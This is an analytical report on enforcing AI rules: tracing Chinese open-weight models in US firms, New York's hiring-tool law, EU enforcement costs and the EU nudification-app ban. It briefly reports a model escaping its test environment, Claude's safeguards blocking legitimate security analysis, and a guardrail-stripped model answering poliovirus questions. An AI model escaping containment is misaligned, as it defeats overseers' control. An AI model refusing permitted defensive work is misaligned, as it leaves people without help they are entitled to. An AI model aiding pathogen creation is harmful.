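Congress could identify the three companies it has questioned about Chinese models without inspectors because each company's use had already been disclosed by the company or its leaders. Executives would stop making such disclosures if they could lead to a fine. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Tolomia (2026) notes in *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* that a founder of the delivery company had posted about its use of Kimi K2.6. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese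 companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anysphere acknowledged basing the latest version of its programming tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model.

An authority could start by requesting information and documents from companies. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere about their use of Chinese models, why they chose them and any communication with the developers. The committees also asked the employees involved to attend a briefing. A large company would struggle to keep a lie consistent across engineers, invoices and internal messages, especially if an engineer could earn a reward for reporting it, though a small start-up with loyal employees might succeed.

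Renaming a model does little to hide its origin if the authority can get the model file. A fine-tuned model normally keeps the original's vocabulary of text fragments and its structure, which in K3's case includes 896 specialised blocks. Its weights also stay close to the original values, because fine-tuning involves so little training. The Hamburg recruitment firm's fine-tune took less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into K3. An inspector could download K3 and compare the two files number by number. Companies often store weights with less precision to save memory, which makes the comparison less exact but should rarely hide a match.

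Distillation is a more serious problem. A company could have K3 answer millions of questions and train a different model on the answers. The new model would have learned much from K3 but need not share its structure or weights. An inspector would have to rely on records of the training data, which the company could delete. Questioning the new model wouldn't establish its origin either, because a model that calls itself Kimi may contain Moonshot's weights or may only have learned from text that Kimi wrote.

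The hardest step for regulators may be getting the model file. Tom's Hardware notes that a company can run a model in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators are unlikely to see it. The industry, in its defence of open weights, concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace". Many companies may not know which models they are using, since TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* observes that businesses may encounter fine-tuned Chinese models inside other software. A ban would therefore have to make software sellers declare the origin of their models, or punish only companies that knew they were using Chinese ones.

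The law would also have to define when a model stops being Chinese. Anysphere, an American company, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and has since been bought by SpaceX, a major Pentagon contractor. If the Secretary of Defense issued guidance against Moonshot's models under Section 1532, SpaceX would need to know whether Composer 2 still counts as AI "developed by" Moonshot. The section covers "successor" models from DeepSeek and High Flyer, but does not mention models that others have altered. A strict definition would catch products in which most of the recent work is American, while a loose one would let companies escape the ban with brief fine-tuning.

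### What American companies would lose

There is no official count of American companies that build on Chinese models, because companies do not have to report it. The available figures measure usage. According to the Reuters report, the three models that processed the most text on the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese. This ranking does not show what share of American companies use Chinese models, because OpenRouter also has customers outside the United States and a few heavy users can outweigh thousands of light ones. TechRepublic mentions nearly 200 American start-ups that have objected to broad restrictions, but some of them may not use Chinese models and may only fear higher prices.

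Businesses can save a lot of money by using Chinese models. Tom's Hardware lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $50. A company that generates 10 billion tokens a month would pay $8,700 for the first and $500,000 for the second, so it could gain almost $6 million a year by breaking a ban. By Becker's reasoning, if the company had a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $29 million to deter it. This comparison exaggerates the gain, since the company could legally use a cheaper American model instead, including an open one such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. Coinbase's savings are a more realistic example. Its chief executive says that models like GLM-5.2 and Kimi cut its AI spending nearly in half, even though its usage increased.

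Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA and well over a hundred other organisations argued against restrictions in a letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They said open weights let a business use a cheap model for simple tasks, keep control of its data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. They also wanted people defending against hackers to have models as capable as the hackers' own. According to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), NVIDIA organised the letter, and OpenAI and Google signed it a few days later. Anthropic, which wants safety testing before release, did not sign.

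Companies on both sides have a financial interest in the dispute. NVIDIA sells processors to whoever runs a model, and cloud companies rent them out. DoorDash signed the letter a few days before Congress wrote to ask about its use of Kimi. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have warned politicians about open models, would gain customers if cheaper rivals disappeared. The Decoder quotes Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, calling the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but they are a reason for some skepticism about their predictions of disaster.

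The best evidence for the defensive argument comes from July, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that the company first tried Anthropic's Claude models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Uren adds that the model helped it work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending any sensitive data to another company. A ban could exempt security work, as the waivers in Section 1532 do, but the exemption would have to apply automatically because a company under attack cannot wait weeks for a waiver.

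Downloaded models also protect companies from losing access because of their own government's orders. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner's access to Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the restriction within three weeks. By then, according to *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn 2026), many more businesses were talking about open models as a fallback, and the most capable of those came from China. A ban on Chinese models would take away that fallback.

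Brookings compares a ban to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. Chinese retaliation is hard to predict. China could restrict exports of rare earths, the minerals that electronics manufacturers need, as TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* suggests. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026) describes new Chinese rules that let the authorities forbid companies to comply with certain foreign measures and restrict the market access of those that disobey. An American manufacturer with factories in both countries could break one government's law by obeying the other's. China would have less reason to use these rules against a disclosure requirement than against a blacklist, which is partly why American officials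 are considering disclosure.

### People who intend harm

A ban on business use would address some of the worries about Chinese models fairly well. Members of Congress fear that American companies will come to depend on suppliers under Beijing's control, and officials have talked of publicising possible backdoors. Brookings finds little or no evidence for most of the claimed security threats, but any real ones would arise inside the companies using the models, so a ban would deal with them. It would also make accidents less likely, because fewer businesses would give K3 access to their networks. MacCarthy mentions cybersecurity researchers who reported that K3 had escaped from its test environment, without breaking into anyone else's systems.

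Politicians sometimes bring deliberate misuse into the same discussion, although it is a separate problem. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) announces the letter to DoorDash and ends with a warning that extremists are turning to models without safety guardrails. Stopping DoorDash from using Kimi would have no effect on those extremists. MacCarthy gives a more alarming example. When Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, told a Chinese open model whose guardrails had been removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, the model answered.

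Forbidding companies to host a model does more against such users than forbidding companies to use it, at least for models as large as K3. A model small enough to run on a gaming card doesn't need a host. The providers that sell access through OpenRouter know which model they are selling and could drop it overnight. A company that rents out empty servers doesn't normally know which files its customers load, so it would have to search their machines to enforce a ban. Honest customers would resent that, and a determined criminal could rent a server in another country.

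## What enforcement costs: New York City's hiring law and Europe's AI authorities

New York City has regulated one use of AI for longer than most governments. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law binds the employer, not the companies that train the models or sell the tools, most of which are outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer in Manhattan that ranked applicants with Kimi K3 would have the same duties as one using American software. The city's record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how use-based law works in practice, though hardly any of it concerns open-weight models specifically.

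### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor groups applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and calculates the share of each group that the tool selects. The auditor then divides each share by the highest one to get that group's impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

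The employer must publish a summary of the audit. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that it will do so and what the tool will assess. But the law sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the enforcing agency, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

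Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means.

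Suppose two employers buy the same ranking tool. The first gives the tool's score a weight of 50% and the interview 30%. The score outweighs every other criterion, so this employer needs an audit. The second gives the score and the interview 40% each, so it needs no audit and doesn't have to notify applicants. Nobody outside a company can see how it weights these criteria, and the company may never have written the percentages down.

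*Null Compliance* found companies announcing that they do not rely solely on automated tools, which does not exempt them from the law. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that many employers claim some human involvement and then ignore the law, which she said "has no teeth".

### What 155 students found

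In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
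|---|---|---|---|
| Had openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a covered tool, or may have sent its notices by email, which is legal and which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. It may also have never heard of the law, or have paid for an audit and hidden the result. The study therefore rejects the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law affected at least one company's behaviour.

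The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the sample had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

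An employer concerned only about money might well hide a bad audit. A published ratio of 0.6 is evidence for anyone suing it for discrimination, and such a lawsuit can cost far more than a fine under Local Law 144. The city also cannot impose the fine unless it learns that the audit exists.

### What the city missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city agency received two complaints about automated hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

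Part of the explanation is that the city's 311 helpline often failed to pass complaints to the agency. The Comptroller's staff tested the helpline by posing as callers with complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

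The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving matters such as the auditors' independence and the data they used, though nobody has proved that any of these broke the law. The agency had taken its list of companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the list left out employers that had published nothing, which are more likely to be breaking the law.

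*Null Compliance* had described the agency as lacking the power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempted it. The agency attributed this to a lack of means. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then ran the agency, told the City Council that it lacked expertise in both AI and discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

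### After the audit

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had found. The agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would not have such evidence if it waited for complaints.

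A new mayor took office in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, formerly the head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the agency. The agency now has far more money. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) put its budget at about $78.5 million and announced 181 new posts by the 2029 financial year. None of the recent victories it lists, which include $5 million from three delivery apps and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees, involved Local Law 144.

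AI has since become a higher priority for the agency. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy, announced in the autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. The extra staff and a new data analysis division make this warning more credible than it would have been in 2025, although law firms have an interest in alarming their clients. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

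### Who will enforce the European rules

In the EU, the AI Office in Brussels supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities will supervise most of the companies that build or use high-risk systems, such as the recruitment firm in Hamburg.

In late July 2026 the AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. They have to cover biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission in a May letter that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Office had also struggled to get access to some closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which is not a problem with open weights such as K3's.

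The national authorities started late. Each member state had to name a single contact point for the Act by 2 August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one by March 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, takes that count from a European Parliament briefing and in August still described national preparations as lagging. The count is an imperfect measure of readiness, because a country may have named a contact point without hiring inspectors, or hired inspectors without notifying the Commission. Although the delay matters less now that the duties for hiring systems start in December 2027, it is still a poor sign for the part of the Act that covers the most companies.

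European law avoids New York's worst drafting problem. A system that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk no matter how much weight the employer gives the ranking, so the Hamburg firm could not avoid that classification by giving the interview equal weight. The firm could still keep quiet about having such a system.

### How many companies, and what inspecting them would cost

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by mid-2025. The number has grown since, and 100 is a reasonable assumption for the end of 2026. A 2025 survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about a fifth of firms with ten or more employees used AI, or roughly 300,000 companies. That is 3,000 companies for every model. Even with 300 models, there would be 1,000 companies for each.

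Most of those companies use AI for things like marketing texts, for which the Act requires little or nothing. Eurostat's figure also leaves out the smallest firms, some of which use AI in hiring.

The cost of inspecting 1% of the 300,000 each year depends on three further assumptions:

- An inspection takes 20 working days, enough to read the documentation, watch the system in use, test it on sample cases and write a decision.
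- An inspector has 200 working days a year for inspections.
- An inspector costs €100,000 a year. New York's 181 new posts will cost $17.9 million in staff pay, or about $99,000 each, so this leaves a little for overheads.

The 3,000 inspections would then take 60,000 working days, or 300 inspectors, and cost €30 million a year. The table also shows a higher inspection rate and a narrower group, assuming that one company in ten uses AI for a high-risk purpose.

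| Companies covered | Inspected each year | Inspections | Inspectors | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300,000 | 1% | 3,000 | 300 | €30 million |
| All 300,000 | 20% | 60,000 | 6,000 | €600 million |
| 30,000 with high-risk uses | 1% | 300 | 30 | €3 million |
| 30,000 with high-risk uses | 20% | 6,000 | 600 | €60 million |

The least certain number is the length of an inspection. All these costs would fall by three quarters if each inspection took five days, and would triple if each took 60.

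€30 million is not much money for the EU. It is about €100 for each company that uses AI, and 300 inspectors would mean 11 per member state. But it would deter very little. If inspectors visited 1% of companies a year, a company could expect an inspection once a century. The hypothetical Hamburg firm, whose maximum fine for neglecting the high-risk duties is €150,000, would face an expected fine of €1,500 a year even if every inspection uncovered the breach. Raising the chance of getting caught to the 20% assumed in the earlier calculation would cost €600 million if inspectors chose companies at random.

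Concentrating on high-risk uses brings that down to €60 million, which seems affordable. But the authority would have to know which 30,000 companies to visit. Providers of high-risk systems must register them, so honest companies will identify themselves. When a company doesn't register, the authority will have the same problem as New York has with silent employers, because it won't know whether the company is breaking the law or has nothing to register.

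By the same measure, the AI Office's 36 evaluators cost about €3.6 million a year. Supervising developers takes far fewer people, even though each evaluation is harder. But a foreign developer of open weights may ignore an order or be unable to carry it out.

### Can existing regulators do it cheaply?

Supporters of regulating use would say that this estimate counts work that governments already pay for. Financial supervisors examine how banks decide on loans, and medical regulators assess software that diagnoses patients. Adding questions about AI to an existing inspection costs much less than starting a new one. American agencies took this position in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), declaring that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems".

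The argument is strong for banks and hospitals because they are used to inspections, they keep records and their regulators employ specialists. The AI Act relies on financial supervisors to enforce its rules against banks. Ordinary employers are different because no official routinely checks how a software company or a chain of gyms chooses its staff.

New York also shows the limits of giving a new law to an existing regulator. The agency already licensed tens of thousands of businesses and had lawyers, investigators and the power to demand documents. It knew how to find companies but not how to assess a bias audit, and for two years it received no funding to learn.

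#### Complaints

Relying on complaints also saves money, since the public looks for violations for free, and it works well for some laws. The same agency received 1,311 complaints under its other worker protection laws in 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Worker Protection Data 2023*. Almost half came from freelancers, typically over late or missing pay, and nearly 300 concerned sick leave.

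Unlike a freelancer, who knows when a client hasn't paid, a rejected applicant usually gets a polite email or no reply and can't tell whether a person or a model made the decision. The city makes complaining harder by asking for the name and type of the tool in each complaint. Applicants would normally learn these from the notice, so the employers that break the law most completely, by sending no notice, are the hardest to complain about.

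The comparison isn't quite fair to Local Law 144. The helpline misrouted most of the test calls, and the agency sends discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, so its count of two complaints may be too low. Better phone routing would produce more complaints but is unlikely to produce hundreds, because it wouldn't tell applicants how employers had rejected them.

The company's employees are better placed to report a breach because they can see the tool on their screens. Outsiders can also help. The Cornell students, who worked for extra course credit, spent at most about 310 hours searching in total, and their work helped supply the list of companies that the city later reviewed. A public register of audits would have made their search unnecessary, but the city never set one up.

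#### Lawsuits

Lawsuits cost the state little and give claimants' lawyers access to internal documents that job seekers would not otherwise see. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue, so they must sue under older laws. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes two cases that test how far those laws extend. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the seller of a hiring tool can be liable for discrimination. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns whether a tool's scores on applicants count as consumer reports, which people have a right to know about.

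If the claimants win, one judgment could change software that thousands of employers use, a wider effect than any city inspector could have. But both defendants are large suppliers that a rejected applicant can identify. When an employer ranks applicants with its own fine-tuned copy of K3, they have no supplier to sue and may never learn what the tool is called.

Older laws also depend on governments that want to enforce them. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, by Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal employment regulator, calls civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring to account. The most useful part is the rule on disparate impact, which forbids selection methods that disadvantage a group without being necessary for the job, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The rule suits AI because claimants don't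 have to prove intent, which a model doesn't have. The Trump administration is attacking that rule, and Mills reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that enforcing it contradicts the Civil Rights Act. Private claimants can still sue, but they may have to do so without the federal regulator's help.

An authority with few inspectors would do best to start with sellers of hiring tools, like the software maker in Munich, whose customers all use the same product. Open-weight models make this approach less effective because a company that would once have bought a tool can now download a model and build its own, as the Hamburg firm did. Inspectors can't find such a company through a seller's customer list.

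## The European ban on nudification apps

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of them naked. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a typical site that asks for an email address, accepts almost any portrait from the internet and provides the first few pictures free. The EU has banned such systems since 2 December 2026. Unlike hiring rules, which govern how companies do something lawful, this ban forbids one application of AI altogether. Many of the apps' customers are private individuals, and Köver notes that even children can operate them.

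The ban was in good part a response to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. At the start of 2026, users made a very large number of sexualised pictures of real people with it. The European Parliament approved the ban in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What the law forbids

Article 5(1)(ba), as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of any AI system that creates or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the depiction. A companion provision covers child sexual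 abuse material.

Article 5(1a) narrows the ban. A company may not offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such pictures. It also may not offer a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if the pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. This second rule is the relevant one for Grok and other general image tools. Use is illegal only if the deployer is trying to make the forbidden material, so an advertising agency does not break the law when a poorly designed tool produces a nude by accident.

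The recitals, which explain how to read the law, exclude cartoons, virtual fitting rooms that expose no intimate parts, and most medical uses from the ban. Brightening an existing nude photograph is also allowed. A company that sells a tool for making intimate pictures of consenting adults needs a way to collect and prove their consent.

The ban partly regulates how developers make general image tools, because the safeguards it calls for include cleaning the training data before training the model. Supporters of use-based law could still cite it as an example of their approach, since it names an application and the recitals say that developers may continue building the technical capability.

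### Which safeguards survive a download

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) list possible safeguards. These are adequate if they match the state of the art, account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, and demonstrably prevent the pictures or make them sufficiently less likely. A company that runs its own service can use every safeguard on the list, but most of them stop working once people have the model's weights.

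| Safeguard | On a company's own service | In a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing nude images from the training data | Works fairly well | Lasts until someone fine-tunes the model on new ones |
| Training the model to refuse | Works, though some users find ways around it | Fine-tuning can remove it |
| Filtering prompts and finished pictures | The company can keep improving the filters | The user can delete them |
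| Watching for abuse and closing accounts | Works if the company pays attention | Impossible |

Stability AI, the London company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion, released the first version with a filter for sexual images that users could switch off by editing the code. For version 2, in late 2022, it removed sexual images from the training data, but many people kept using the older version.

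After misuse comes to light, a provider has to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, according to the recitals, which mention open-source releases as an example. Presumably, a developer that cannot repair downloaded copies doesn't have to. But it must still have adequate safeguards in place at the time of release. A strict authority could conclude that no open image model able to draw realistic nudes can meet this requirement, because anyone can remove its safeguards.

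Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against going that far. It argued that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple independent research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it. The condition about "significant technical modification" partly addresses this concern, since it protects developers whose models make the forbidden pictures only after somebody has substantially changed them. But the changes most useful for making such pictures are small. A LoRA is a file of extra weights that a user loads alongside an image model to teach it a particular subject or style. Making one takes some skill, but loading someone else's takes a few clicks. Developers of open image models have little to fear from the ban if loading a LoRA counts as a significant modification, but otherwise they have to anticipate every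 LoRA that strangers might publish.

### People who publish fine-tuned versions

The ban treats the person who makes the LoRA more strictly than the one-third rule for general-purpose models does, because Article 5 has no computation threshold and applies based on what a system is for. Alexandersson (2026) argues in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that somebody who adapts an open image model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux to undress people in pictures becomes a provider in their own right. Köver reads the new rules the same way, including for people who remove a model's safeguards.

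Article 5 prohibits AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as a system until someone adds software to run it. Alexandersson accepts that the ban may cover a finished tool more clearly than the distribution of weights. The ban also covers only commercial supply, so it may not apply to a hobbyist who uploads LoRAs for free.

On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for it. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the draft supplements the existing guidelines on prohibited practices, covers both new bans and is open for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version will be most useful for open-weight image models if it clarifies when a modification is significant and whether publishing weights or a LoRA can count as offering a system.

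The sites that host these files are easier to deal with than the people who upload them. In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European watchdog, tested leading image tools on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that seven of the nine top tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, without significant modification, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation. Hugging Face has staff in Paris and a reputation to protect, so a European authority can expect it to respond to requests. Its rivals may be less cooperative, and people can still share a deleted LoRA by email because the file is so small.

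### How the trade works

Few customers of nudification services know or care which model they are using. They pay for convenience, and a chain of other companies helps provide it.

| Part of the trade | Examples | What an authority can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open image models | Stability AI in London, Black Forest Labs (the maker of Flux) in Freiburg, Alibaba in China | Demand safeguards before release | Older versions remain in circulation |
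| Model hosting | Hugging Face | Have tools and LoRAs removed | People upload them elsewhere |
| Nudification sites and apps | Small companies, often offshore | Fine them or order them to withdraw | They may have no assets in the EU |
| App stores | Apple, Google | Press them to remove apps | Websites don't need an app store |
| Search and advertising | Google Search, Meta | Press them to drop results and reject adverts | Operators return under new names |
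| Hosting, domains and payment | Cloud companies, registrars, card companies | Ask or order them to stop serving a site | Other suppliers, cryptocurrency |

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were online at the time. Another 22 appeared on what they call gateway sites, where a page about a named politician, often with her portrait, contains no illegal picture but links directly to a nudification app.

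The search also found 26 members in entries that the search index had kept for websites that no longer existed, including some whose domains authorities had seized. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to automatically remove all results for seized domains, and want legal duties of care for payment firms, hosts and domain registrars as well as app stores. They also ask the EU to apply the ban to gateway sites and to the misuse of open-weight models.

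App stores have a financial interest in nudification apps. PrimeTel's *Big Tech under fire as regulators demand total wipeout* reports on a case in which prosecutors accuse Apple and Google of taking 15% to 30% of every payment made inside eight such apps in Apple's store and five in Google's. These are allegations, but the stores usually charge that commission, and a company that processes an app's payments can hardly claim it had no way of knowing the app existed.

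### Fines and small operators

The Act's maximum fine for banned practices, €35 million or 7% of turnover, is a serious threat to a company like the owner of Grok. But most nudification services are small, and Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the cap for small companies, the lower of these two amounts, applies to this ban too. A service with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000, less than a month's revenue.

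In Becker's terms, the penalty is too low even if the operator is certain to be caught. A site that keeps 30% of its revenue as profit would still be €230,000 ahead after paying the maximum fine once a year. An order to stop could hurt it, as could criminal penalties, which member states may add. An order to stop works only if the operator obeys it or a supplier can cut the operator off.

Offenders are at least easy to find. A nudification site has to attract customers, so officials can find it with a search engine, whereas an employer can hide a hiring tool. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, names national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, which Köver says has received more than 40 new posts for its tasks under the Act. Those posts have to cover both this ban and all the regulator's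 other AI duties.

The Commission supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform, so it can act against Grok on X directly. Authorities were already investigating Grok before the ban. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists formal investigations by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators into AI-generated sexualised images. Grok is relatively easy to regulate because it runs on its owner's servers and the owner can change what it does for every user at once.

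### The letters of 2 December

On the first day of the ban, the Commission also wrote to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It used the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Stanciuc reports that the four must explain how nudification apps reach users through them and what they have done to limit this.

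The letters are requests for information, not allegations of a breach. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the European Commission can open formal proceedings, which can end in a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Progress has been slow. The Commission first asked both app stores in October 2025 how they managed the risk of users, including minors, downloading "nudify apps", and it asked them again over a year later.

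The DSA is of limited use against individual pictures. Commission official Prabhat Agarwal explains in IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* that it governs platforms' systems and processes, not individual items. The fastest way to remove a picture that breaks national law is through a removal order from a national authority, which a platform can carry out within hours.

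The new ban strengthens the DSA by making apps that advertise undressing people plainly illegal in all 27 member states. Berlin's complaint about DeepSeek's app rested on a disputed point of law, which gave Apple and Google a reason to hesitate. A store that keeps an app advertising undressing could not cite similar legal doubt. General photo editors that can also undress people will be harder to judge, since their legality depends on the quality of their safeguards.

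### What earlier action achieved

The best evidence on whether such measures work comes from the United States. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 Chiu's office said ten sites had closed or were no longer accessible in California. One company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

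Ten out of 16 is a good result for one city's lawyers, particularly against defendants in several countries. But the count includes sites that only blocked Californians, who could still reach them with a VPN, and it does not show how many operators reopened under another name. Many other nudification sites also stayed in business after the lawsuit. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 of them and estimated that they had a combined 18.5 million visitors a month. The two studies covered different sites, and one counted visits while the other counted visitors, so the figures cannot show whether traffic fell.

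Indicator also found that 62 of the 85 sites used hosting or delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare and that 54 let customers log in with a Google account. A few large American companies could therefore have quickly disrupted most of the market by withdrawing their services. Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known website for deepfake pornography, stayed online through years of public criticism but shut down in May 2025, announcing that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently.

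Advertising may be a similar weak point. The researcher Alexios Mantzarlis counted more than 8,000 adverts for a service called CrushAI on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of January 2025 and found that about 90% of its traffic came from Facebook and Instagram. Meta had removed many such adverts before, but the advertiser kept returning with new accounts and domain names. In June 2025 Meta sued in Hong Kong to stop the company behind CrushAI from advertising. Without traffic from Meta's platforms, the service would presumably lose most of its business, though it could look for customers on other networks. The case also suggests why the Commission wrote to Meta, which had been paid for the adverts and sued only after outsiders had publicised them.

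### The American law on publication

The United States has no federal ban on nudification tools. Its Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. Publishing pictures of adults carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The Act also punishes threats to publish. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

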